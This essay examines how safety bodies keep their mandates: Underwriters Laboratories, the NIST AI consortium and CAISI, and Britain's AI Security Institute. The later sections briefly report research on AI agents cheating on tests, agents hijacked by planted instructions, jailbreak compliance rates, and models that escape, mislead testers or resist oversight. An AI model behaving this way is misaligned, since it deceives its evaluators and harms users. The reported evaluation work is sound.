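At the 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago, 100,000 Edison bulbs lit the Palace of Electricity while fires kept breaking out in the cheap jute that covered it. The city's fire insurers turned to William Henry Merrill, a young electrical inspector, according to the company history *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*. The fair ended without a major electrical fire, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*. Merrill then opened a small laboratory with $350 of equipment. He signed its first test report on March 24, 1894, according to UL Research Institutes' *129 Years*.

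Insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories because they lost money when insured buildings burned. They gained nothing from approving an unsafe lamp, whoever had made it, so their interest in preventing fires matched the public's. They had less reason to pay for tests of dangers that hurt people without damaging insured property.

Manufacturers paid for testing because approval helped them sell, and their fees eventually replaced the insurers' money. By 1998 testing and service fees supported UL, which was still a non-profit, and more than 14 billion new products carried its mark that year. Merrill, the founder, would probably not have minded this change. UL's *Engineering Progress* (2019) opens with a remark in which he lists manufacturers first among the people the laboratory was helping, ahead of buyers, users and property owners. But the change reversed the payer's incentive, because manufacturers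 wanted their products to pass.

### Writing a standard

UL published its first safety standard in 1903, for tin-clad fire doors, and has since written more than 1,700. A standard specifies how to build a product and which tests it must pass. Anyone can propose a change, often after a series of accidents. A committee of manufacturers, regulators, safety specialists and others debates the draft and votes on it after public comment.

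Most of UL's standards are also American National Standards, so they must meet the rules of the American National Standards Institute. These rules normally limit any one interest group to a third of the seats on a committee that writes a safety standard. At least two-thirds of the members who vote must approve the text, and members on the losing side can appeal.

Manufacturers belong on these committees because they know how their products fail. They also know which requirements would be cheap for them to meet and expensive for a rival.

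### *ASME v. Hydrolevel*

The landmark legal case on this danger involved another standards writer, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Most American states had written its boiler code into law. The code required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, because a boiler fired without water can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In 1971 a small rival, Hydrolevel, won over an important customer, a Brooklyn gas company, with a design that included a time delay.

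A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. The executive and the subcommittee's chairman, who worked for a boiler insurer, helped to plan a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay complied. ASME's staff passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted the reply without consulting the other members. The reply, on ASME's letterhead, implied that such a delay was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code.

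Hydrolevel sued, and every defendant except ASME settled. ASME argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the US Supreme Court ruled six to three against the society. The majority reasoned that officials who answer such letters speak with the society's authority, so the society is liable for their actions under antitrust law. It added that the prospect of triple damages would push the society to supervise them. The dissenters thought it unfair to punish a non-profit so heavily for a scheme that did not benefit it.

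Two people in this case abused their power to interpret the code without changing its wording, so a rule about balanced committees would not have helped. A better safeguard would have been to require several people with no stake in the product to agree on each interpretation. The chairman was an insurance executive, which is also a reason not to trust insurers too much. An insurer may want safe boilers in general, but one of its executives still helped a manufacturer against a competitor.

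### Earning the mark

A company that wants the UL mark on a new space heater sends samples and design documents to UL Solutions, the business that now does the testing. Engineers check the heater's construction against the standard, then run it in unsafe conditions, such as on its side or draped with cloth. If it passes, the manufacturer may put the mark on heaters that match the tested design.

A manufacturer could submit a good sample and switch to cheaper parts later, so it has to accept continuing checks to keep the UL mark. Inspectors visit the factory, usually unannounced, to compare what it is making with what UL certified, and they can take samples for further tests. How often they visit depends on the product, the volume and the factory's record. According to UL Solutions' *Annual Report 2025* (2026), these checks brought in about 33 percent of its revenue in 2025, more than the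 28 percent from the original certification tests.

Most household goods can legally be sold in America without the UL mark. But the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires an approved laboratory to certify much of the electrical equipment in workplaces, and many retailers and building inspectors look for a certification mark. OSHA has approved several laboratories besides UL, so a client that dislikes a result can take its next product elsewhere. A client can also press for a quick decision or argue that a borderline result is a pass.

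No single client matters very much to UL Solutions, though. In 2025 it had more than 80,000 customers and revenue of about $3.1 billion, an average of less than $40,000 each, although the largest must pay far more. All of them are buying a mark that other people trust, so passing a dangerous heater to please one client would risk the income from the rest. The company's summary of risks for investors lists damage to its brand first.

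*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, a 2013 experiment by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, suggests that how auditors are paid matters when this pressure from reputation is weak. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The effect is probably smaller at UL, which has more to lose than a small auditing firm, but the experiment is still a reason to have someone recheck UL's work.

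### Three organisations

UL created a for-profit subsidiary, UL LLC, in 2012, according to SuperMoney's *Underwriters Laboratories*. The group took its present form in 2022. UL Research Institutes, a charity that studies hazards, is the sole member of UL Standards & Engagement, a non-profit that writes the standards. UL Standards & Engagement controls UL Solutions, the company that tests products for money.

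UL Solutions listed on the New York Stock Exchange in April 2024. Underwriters Laboratories' *Reports on Federal Awards in Accordance with the Uniform Guidance*, the parent charity's accounts, describes the listing and two later share sales. UL Standards & Engagement sold all the shares, so the money went to the non-profit side.

| Sale | Shares sold | Price per share |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 38.9 million | $28 |
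| September 2024 | 23.0 million | $49 |
| December 2025 | 14.4 million | $78 |

The sales raised $3.2 billion after costs. By the end of 2025 the parent and its subsidiaries held investments of $6.55 billion, more than twice UL Solutions' annual revenue. UL Standards & Engagement still owned about 62 percent of the shares. Its special class of stock, which carries extra votes, gave it 94.3 percent of the voting power, according to UL Solutions' prospectus for the last sale. Outside investors therefore have a claim on more than a third of the profits but almost no say in who runs the company.

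### Whether the split protected the mandate

The people who write UL's standards no longer work for UL Solutions, which sells the tests and tells investors that it cannot control the standards writers. They also have an endowment that no client can withdraw. Few safety bodies have one, and INPO, for example, still relies on dues from the utilities it inspects.

However, the control runs the other way, because UL Standards & Engagement owns most of UL Solutions, which earns more when standards and regulations call for more testing. UL Solutions lists a reduction in required inspections among its business risks. UL's standards may therefore be biased towards unnecessary tests, which would cost manufacturers money without making anyone safer. Rival laboratories can test to the same standards, which reduces UL's gain but does not remove it.

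There is more reason to worry about laxity inside UL Solutions. The company says it aims to be its customers' most trusted partner in "safety, security and sustainability", and it plans to grow partly by winning a larger "share of wallet" from existing customers. It sells advice and software as well as tests, and it warns that a conflict between advising and certifying could damage its reputation or its accreditations. One safeguard is a ban on selling consultancy to customers whose medical devices it assesses under certain European, British and international schemes (UL Solutions, 2024). Shareholders also expect rising profits. In the last quarter of 2025 the company took a $37 million restructuring charge while its adjusted profit margin rose by 4.6 percentage points (UL Solutions, 2026). It is unclear from these figures whether the savings came from offices and software or from engineers'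 time on each test.

Direct evidence on test quality is scarce. There seems to be no public study comparing the failure rates of UL-certified products before and after 2012, or before and after the listing, as researchers have compared Responsible Care's members with non-members. The best-known failure came much earlier. In 1980 Reliance Electric, which had recently bought the circuit-breaker maker Federal Pacific Electric, disclosed that Federal Pacific had used deceptive practices to get UL's approval. UL was entirely non-profit when it approved the breakers, which were installed in a great many American homes.

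Non-profit status did not prevent that failure, so the stock market listing won't necessarily make another more likely. The split seems to have protected standards writing fairly well. For testing, the public mostly has to rely on UL Solutions' concern for its brand, OSHA's oversight, and product recalls, which happen only after harm has occurred.

### From fires to hackers

UL's cybersecurity work grew out of the products it was already testing. A stranger may be able to switch on an internet-connected heater or change the settings on a connected medical pump, and a fire started this way is as dangerous as one caused by a fault. In 2016 UL launched a cybersecurity programme based on a new family of standards, UL 2900. Testers search a product's software for known flaws and malware, and feed it malformed data to see whether it breaks.

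Cybersecurity work looks like a sensible extension of the old mandate. Certification and the checks that follow it still make up about three-fifths of UL Solutions' revenue. But the company does not report cybersecurity revenue separately, so outsiders cannot see how fast it is growing.

The new expertise helped UL win a federal role. In March 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telecommunications, set up the US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for connected household devices such as cameras and baby monitors. The label, modelled on the Energy Star label for efficient appliances, would carry a QR code leading to details such as how long the maker promises security updates. In December 2024 the FCC conditionally approved 11 administrators to authorise companies to use the label. It chose UL as lead administrator, to recommend standards and test procedures,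 run a publicity campaign and liaise between the FCC and the other administrators.

UL submitted its proposed standards in June 2025. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they required a list of each device's components, a secure way to delete the owner's data and a way to return the device to safe settings.

### The inquiry into UL's China ties

That same month, Fox News' *Trump's FCC probes Biden admin Cyber Trust Mark initiative* revealed that the FCC's new chairman, Brendan Carr, had ordered a national security review of the programme. Carr, who had voted for the label in 2024, confirmed the review the next day (Pearson, 2025, *FCC Reviewing Cyber Program on Possible China Links, Carr Says*).

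The case against UL rested on an internal FCC document. It listed 18 UL testing sites in China, three of them "particularly alarming", and a joint venture, UL-CCIC, with the state-owned China Certification & Inspection Group. UL Solutions owns 70 percent of the venture and the Chinese group owns the rest, under a 2002 agreement that now runs to January 2033. Another objection in the document was that Chinese devices could earn the label as easily as American ones. These objections reflected an older fear that Beijing might use a laboratory's staff to learn about weaknesses in devices or to approve flawed ones, since a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work.

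UL declined to discuss the details but told Fox News that it "takes cybersecurity very seriously and has always operated with transparency and integrity". Anne Neuberger, who had overseen the label in the Biden White House, defended it more fully in Nextgov/FCW's *Former Biden cyber chief defends Cyber Trust Mark* (2025). She argued that Americans already filled their homes with insecure Chinese devices, that the label would hold such devices to a US government standard for the first time, and that the FCC could simply require UL to do the testing outside China.

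Matt Pearl, a former National Security Council official who had helped launch the programme, told Cybersecurity Dive that questions about testing in China were legitimate, but that the joint venture alone should not disqualify UL. Another former official called the inquiry "a joke" and said that if Beijing could coerce UL through its Chinese staff, the United States had a bigger problem, because UL tests so many other consumer products. But any competent laboratory can repeat a fire test and expose a false pass, whereas a leaked software flaw may go unnoticed until someone uses it.

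In May 2025 the FCC also barred laboratories owned or controlled by foreign adversaries from testing radio equipment under a separate scheme. In September it began withdrawing recognition from seven laboratories that it described as owned or controlled by the Chinese government, including UL-CCIC (FCC, 2025). Since UL holds 70 percent of UL-CCIC, the description presumably refers to the Chinese partner's minority stake.

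In the same announcement, Carr also linked the action to President Trump's drive to bring industry back to America. The FCC council that ran the review of UL lists "Winning the Tech Race Against China" among its goals. US policy on AI similarly now seeks to lead the writing of international standards. In UL's case the competitiveness goal came from the regulator, while UL had a commercial interest in staying in China. According to UL Solutions' *Segment Information*, China accounted for $761 million, or about a quarter, of its 2025 revenue. Its work there also serves safety, because UL has to inspect factories where they are.

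### UL's withdrawal and the delayed label

UL resigned as lead administrator by letter on December 19, 2025, effective the same day. It said it had delivered many of the "foundational elements" of the job and referred to unspecified "other considerations". In January, Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the inquiry had influenced the decision or was still open. The FCC had paused the programme in June over UL's China ties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). That makes the inquiry the obvious explanation, but neither side has confirmed it, and the FCC has published no finding that UL did anything wrong. Another administrator, CTIA Certification, had already left in August.

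In April 2026 the FCC gave the lead role to the ioXt Alliance, an American non-profit that certifies the security of connected devices, and promised "a greater emphasis on national security" (FCC, 2026). ioXt starts with UL's work, because the FCC was still reviewing the recommendations UL had submitted. It has no federal money. Under the terms in FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026), the administrators share the lead's costs, and the lead bears the risk of loss.

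The Cyber Trust Mark label has yet to reach shops. Commissioner Olivia Trusty took charge of the rollout in late October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*). The FCC is now asking for comments, due by December 23, on how often to recheck certified devices. It proposes renewal every three years and is considering more frequent checks for baby monitors, home cameras and products for children (*FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products*, 2026). UL's factory inspectors have long done similar checks on heaters and lamps.

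A Biden executive order that Trump kept requires every smart device the government buys to carry the label by January 2027. Unless the administration moves that date, federal agencies will have no eligible devices to buy.

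## The NIST AI Safety Institute Consortium: from safety to measurement and adoption

A federal regulator pressured UL from outside. The AI Safety Institute Consortium was more exposed to politics, because a federal agency founded it, ran it and wrote the contract that every member signed.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the part of the US Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that gave NIST many AI-related tasks. Three days later, NIST published a call for members, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023). The consortium would bring together outside organisations to support the US AI Safety Institute, a small new office within NIST.

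NIST wanted the consortium to help build a "measurement science" for AI. Laboratories can test a steel beam by an agreed method and reproduce each other's results, but in 2023 nobody had an equally settled way to test whether a chatbot would help someone make a weapon or how often it treated job applicants unfairly.

### The founding tasks

The consortium's nine tasks included helping to write guidelines for developing AI safely, designing tests for capabilities that could cause harm, and improving red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. Members were also to develop tools for authenticating digital content and study how people make sense of AI in different settings. NIST described the project as serving the priorities in Biden's order.

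From the beginning, NIST also had commercial aims for the consortium, hoping to reduce market uncertainty and encourage innovation. When the consortium launched in February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said its work would help "maintain America's competitive edge", in a statement published by the Federation of American Scientists, which had just joined. Any drift therefore has to be measured from a mandate that put safety first but already included competitiveness.

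### Who joined and what they signed

More than 600 organisations applied to join the consortium in the 75 days NIST allowed. NIST had accepted more than 200 by February 2024, and the consortium later grew to more than 280. The first members, listed by NIST (2024), included Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Bank of America and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. The enthusiastic statements in NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives* come from a clinic, a pediatric mental health company and the State of California, as well as from groups that specialise in AI risk, such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous behaviour.

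NIST accepted complete applications on a first-come, first-served basis. The consortium's members had no votes to balance, so NIST did not need the limits on interest groups that UL's standards committees have.

Each member signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with NIST and promised to contribute expertise, data, models, computing infrastructure or meeting space. The law lets a federal laboratory such as NIST contribute staff and equipment to these partnerships but not money, so no member had a grant to lose. NIST did not depend on members' dues, and it kept the power to set the agenda.

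According to NIST, members were working in five areas by December 2024, when they first met in person: managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and model safety and security. An earlier plan had included a group on "Society and Technology". Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, attended the planning workshop in November 2023 and asked NIST to have every group consider bias and discrimination. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025), she recalls that NIST did not do so, and that the Society and Technology group became the Safety and Security group. By her account, the consortium had begun to narrow its focus while Biden was still president.

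In 2023 NIST promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", but it never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

### The revised agreement of early 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, and signed his own order on American leadership in AI three days later. Fortune (2025) discussed whether the administration would gut the AI Safety Institute, although the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing.

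NIST changed the members' agreement first. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST, in new instructions to the institute's partners, had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. It asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". According to the Wired story, reprinted by EMEA Tribune as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, NIST had also dropped the development of tools for tracing the origin of digital content and labelling synthetic content.

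The public would not have noticed the change, because few outsiders saw the contract that bound members. NIST's web page for the group, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*, still listed all nine original tasks after an update on March 14, 2025, including tools for authenticating content.

A measurement agency can reasonably test models for political slant, since users may not notice it. But a government can decide which slant counts according to its own politics. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) described the directive as a test for an agency that had long guarded its reputation for being apolitical.

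### The institute becomes a center for standards and innovation

In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a few months after Britain changed "Safety" to "Security" in its own institute's name. He complained in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The center remained inside NIST and became industry's main government contact for testing AI.

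Lutnick gave the center six tasks. Four mainly concern security: writing guidelines for secure AI systems, testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, looking for hidden backdoors in foreign models, and coordinating this work with other agencies. The other two concern competitiveness. One was to compare American and adversary systems and assess how widely other countries' AI is being adopted. The other was to defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and help ensure American dominance of international standards.

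Some of the security tasks also protect people, but Lutnick's list did not include accidents, malfunctions or unfair treatment by AI systems that nobody had attacked or misused.

By March 2026 the emphasis had moved further towards competitiveness. In slides for an outside advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center. Only two, deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries, were about security. The other three were spreading AI through the American economy, shaping conditions abroad to favour American AI, and tracking competition with China.

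### The consortium's new name

The center received its new mandate almost a year before the consortium officially did. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST convene the consortium to "promote the development of AI". NIST acted on this on May 29, 2026, when it renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium. The announcement emphasized AI measurement, innovation and adoption, and listed "promoting the use of U.S.-developed AI technology and systems" among the consortium's aims.

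The change is clearest in a sentence that NIST has kept reusing. In every version, the consortium exists to identify "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics", but NIST and the White House have changed what those techniques are supposed to promote.

| Date | What the techniques and metrics are to promote |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" |
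| July 2025 | "the development of AI" |
| May 2026 | "the development and use of AI" |
| October 2026 | "the development of super intelligence (SI)" |

The kinds of expertise NIST sought from members changed in a similar way. It listed 17 in 2023, but by October 2026 its page for new applicants listed only 11. NIST had dropped safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red-teaming, human-AI collaboration, and socio-technical methods, which study how a technology and its users affect each other. It had added only security vulnerabilities. Most of the technical subjects stayed, including methods for explaining why a model gave a particular answer.

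The new task groups are more similar to the old ones than these lists suggest. The table pairs each of the five areas from 2024 with the closest of the six groups from 2026, although the matches are approximate.

| Work in 2024 | Closest task group in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Generative AI risk management | Tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts |
| Evaluations | Evaluation and measurement methods; draft standards for testing |
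| Red-teaming | Limitations of generative AI, including weakness under attack |
| Model safety and security | Chemical and biological security |
| Synthetic content | None |
| None | Standard forms for documenting data, models and tests |

The group on the limitations of generative AI will work with the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which sponsors research for American intelligence agencies. The group will study misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, to help analysts use language models with confidence. These flaws would matter just as much in a hospital, but because the intended users are intelligence analysts, the group may choose tests that suit them and may be unable to publish some results.

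The restarted chemical and biological group has the closest link to the consortium's founding purpose. It will share ways of measuring what models can do in those fields, and its results could help prevent deaths whoever uses them. NIST's word "restarting" implies that the original group had stopped.

The rest of the consortium also seems to have been quiet. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, NIST said it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August. It is hard to say that adoption work displaced safety work in 2025, because members may have been doing little of either.

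One part of the old agenda, authenticating digital content, has returned, at least on paper. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), a summary of the official notice, lists it among the focus areas, along with health care, agriculture, high-security data centers and the monitoring of AI systems after release. NIST can also set up separate groups for national security research and choose their members itself. Foreign organisations may still apply to the consortium, although it now aims to promote American technology.

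### "Super Intelligence"

The center got its third name because the government changed its term for artificial intelligence. Trump said in July 2025 that he disliked the word "artificial", and on September 22, 2026, he told the United Nations that American documents would use "Super Intelligence" instead. A week later he signed an executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", requiring the executive branch to adopt the new term and "not acknowledge" the old one. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) links the campaign to the administration's wish for technological dominance.

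Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, but the government now uses it for any AI, including spam filters. By September 30, NIST had complied by retitling its general AI page, which dates from 2017, as *Super intelligence* (2017). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The consortium's name still contained "AI" in late October, although its page for applicants referred to measuring "super intelligence".

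The center's third name did not change its mandate. The six tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match Lutnick's 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable difference is that the new version no longer names the NIST laboratory that the center was to work with on standards. The 2025 change from "safety" to "innovation" mattered much more because it came with new tasks.

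### Testing American models

The center's testing work has grown. In August 2024 the original institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In May 2026 the center made similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

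NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that companies often give the center versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. If a public model refuses to discuss nerve agents, a tester can't find out how much it knows about them, and so how much damage a thief or a clever user could do with it, until the refusal is removed. Experts from other agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Energy Department, take part through a task force on national security risks, and some of the tests can take place in classified settings.

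The center also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. The focus shifted from "safe and trustworthy AI innovation for all" in the 2024 announcement to national security and "the state of international AI competition" in the 2026 announcement.

Even so, the center published research on how AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) cheat on tests to get higher scores. This can happen without anyone attacking the model, so it is a safety problem in the older sense, and it matters for every other evaluation the center does.

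### Testing Chinese models

The center's most obvious new product is its assessments of Chinese models. The AI Action Plan called for them, including checks on whether the models repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points. The center published its first major assessment, of DeepSeek's models, in the autumn of 2025.

Its staff tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks, some measuring skills such as programming and others measuring security. In one security test, AI agents working for a user encountered malicious instructions planted by someone else. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow them as agents based on the leading American models. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, that DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent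 for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

These results are useful to any company, anywhere, that is considering letting an AI agent read its e-mail. The methods also build on the work of the safety institute, which published its first experiments on hijacking agents in January 2025, before its name changed. The center has since built an imitation office suite with thousands of realistic files for such tests, and a system that refines attacks over many rounds until they work.

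The center's comparisons call for caution because it also has a mandate to help American models win, a conflict of interest similar to a paid auditor's. Other researchers can check its results on DeepSeek's models, because DeepSeek publishes their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. This lets researchers download the models and repeat the tests. They can do the same with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that the center assessed in 2026. Nobody outside the center can check its work on unreleased American models in this way.

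The center was also preparing guidelines to help developers prevent adversarial distillation, the unauthorised use of one company's model outputs to train another model. The guidelines would mainly protect American companies' investments, although they could also serve safety, since a copied model can lack the original's safeguards.

### Money and staff

The center's funding is a poor guide to its priorities. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the institute in 2024, about a tenth of INPO's budget in 2010, and the March 2026 slides give no spending figures for each focus area. The consortium is an even smaller expense because its members bring their own resources.

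Chris Fall was the center's director in May 2026. By November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House.

Around April 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help run the center. By October, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) attributed both details to officials quoted by The Information, a news site.

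The practical argument for White House control is that a tiny office in the Commerce Department cannot give orders to the National Security Agency. But the White House also wants American AI companies to beat their rivals. Staff who report to it may find it harder to publish an evaluation that embarrasses one of those companies, even if nobody tells them not to.

### Members could sign or leave

Nobody outside the executive branch had to approve any of these changes. Changing INPO's mission would require the utilities' agreement, and NERC needs a federal commission's approval for its budget, but NIST rewrote the consortium's purpose through a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Its authority to do so comes partly from a 2020 law on AI research, which remains in force. But the consortium's earlier priorities came from Biden's order, and once Trump revoked it,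 NIST could substitute Trump's order and the AI Action Plan.

Members learned of the new direction when NIST sent them an amendment to their contracts. The official notice from NIST (2026) said the agency "may" ask members to sign, but the press release said they must. A member that objected could presumably refuse and leave. Leaving had few drawbacks, but a safety group that left would lose its chance to influence the new draft standards. NIST counted more than 290 organisations in March 2026, before it sent the amendments, so that figure does not show how many accepted the new terms.

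NIST now warns applicants that the consortium's activities are "subject to change based upon current NIST and U.S. Government priorities". A future administration could use the same freedom to make safety a priority again.

The amended contract also restricts what members can say publicly. They may describe the consortium only in one approved statement, which mentions "innovative and secure" AI but not safety, and they may share NIST's own announcements. Members must send NIST drafts of opinion articles for clearance. These rules stop companies from advertising their membership as a federal endorsement, but they also make it hard for a dissatisfied member to explain publicly what has changed. Outsiders have few other ways to find out because NIST says nothing about the consortium's meetings.

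### Whether it was a loss

Oduro argues that it was, because an office serving as "industry's primary point of contact" has given up the idea that universities and civil society should help shape AI research. When governments concentrate on threats to the nation, she writes, they pay less attention to well-documented harms such as discrimination, which fall mostly on people with little power. Her account of the Biden years weakens the contrast a little, since she says that getting NIST to address bias was already "an uphill battle" then and that the original institute was also meant to display American strength.

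Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, took the opposite view in June 2025. In a statement published in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he called the change "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and welcomed its attention to security vulnerabilities and the risks of both domestic and foreign models. NIST says much of the consortium's earlier work will continue.

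Carson was right that the government would keep testing powerful models, as the 40 evaluations show. The narrower focus may have helped, because AI companies are more likely to give an unreleased model to a few specialists on weapons and hacking than to a broad forum. Oduro's criticism applies better to the consortium, which was the part of the project meant for everyone else. NIST left it largely idle and then changed its purpose without giving members a vote.

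Carson added that lawmakers would have to make sure the center had "sufficient resources and authority". That concern looks more serious now that the center has lost its director and stopped publishing. An unpublished evaluation can still be used to fix a model or warn the intelligence agencies, but a hospital can't use it to decide which model to buy. Plans for a private testing body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, could change the center's role again.

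## Britain's AI Security Institute: a new name and the work under it

Britain's AI Security Institute is a government research office with no industry members, unlike the joint bodies in most of these cases. It is a useful test because ministers changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025, and it has published enough since then to show whether its work changed too.

### Founding, money and staff

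*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces the institute to early 2023, when the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, as Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. According to eWeek, the institute originally set out to study every kind of risk, including bias, misinformation and the remote possibility of people losing control of AI. Like the American consortium, it also had an economic aim from the start. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, published by the science and technology department (DSIT), declared the government's determination to seize AI's economic opportunities.

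The institute had far more money than its counterparts. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 overview by the think tank CFG, describes a British government commitment to keep the institute's yearly funding at the 2024–25 level until 2030. The American institute's $10 million covered a single year.

Much of the British money went to hiring. The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gives the number of technical experts as over a hundred in October 2026.

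### What ministers said would change

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name on February 14, 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said the institute's scientists would study whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and how it might undermine human control. He said they were not looking into freedom of speech and were "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination".

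The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release issued that day, added fraud and child sexual abuse to the list. The institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, and set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Kyle also told the institute to test models from any country, and said it would share those results with allies but not with the public.

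Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other programmes in the department, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on reducing discrimination, would deal with bias. This division of labour is reasonable, but those programmes presumably lack the institute's access to unreleased models.

In the press release, Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a ministerial statement, said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". These assurances are hard to reconcile with the goal announced in 2023, and Kraus calls the new position "backpedaling" on the pledge to study bias and misinformation.

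Loss of control, a safety concern, stayed in scope after the change. Kyle told the Munich audience that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that the danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

The political climate favoured the word "security" when the institute was renamed. Days earlier, at a summit in Paris, Britain and the United States had refused to sign a joint statement on AI, and the American vice president had mocked "hand-wringing about safety". Kraus attributes a wider retreat from safety mainly to the Trump administration, but also to geopolitical competition and industry lobbying. Kyle gave a different reason for the new name, saying it matched what most people would expect of such an institute.

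He also wanted to reassure companies and described the institute's testing as "not a barrier to market access". The press release announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to improve public services and help the economy grow. The Sovereign AI unit, another part of government, negotiated the agreement, so the institute itself did not take on promoting the industry.

### What the institute published

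The AI Security Institute's blog lists 25 posts from February 2024 until the renaming and 72 from then until late October 2026. The table compares the two periods by counting posts whose titles and summaries are clearly about one of four subjects. Most of the others concern general testing methods, partnerships and the institute itself. The counts are approximate because sorting the posts involves some judgement.

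| Main subject | Before the renaming | After |
|---|---|---|
| Models that cheat, escape, mislead testers or resist oversight | 1 | 17 |
| Hacking and cyber defence | 1 | 9 |
| Fraud, child abuse images and other crime | 0 | 3 |
| Chatbots' influence on people | 1 | 4 |

The early column understates the range of the work because the institute often covered several subjects in one post. Its May 2024 update, for example, reported tests of models' cyber, chemical, biological and agent abilities. Hogarth was therefore right that the institute worked on security threats from early on. But the largest growth after the renaming was in research on whether people can keep control of AI systems, the part of the old safety agenda that a turn to security might have displaced.

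The grants follow the same pattern. In October 2024 the institute invited bids of up to £200,000 for research on "systemic" safety, and in April 2025, after the renaming, it announced 20 awards, worth at most £4 million in total. In February 2026 it announced funding for 60 projects on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Funding for that programme reached £27 million, including contributions from partners.

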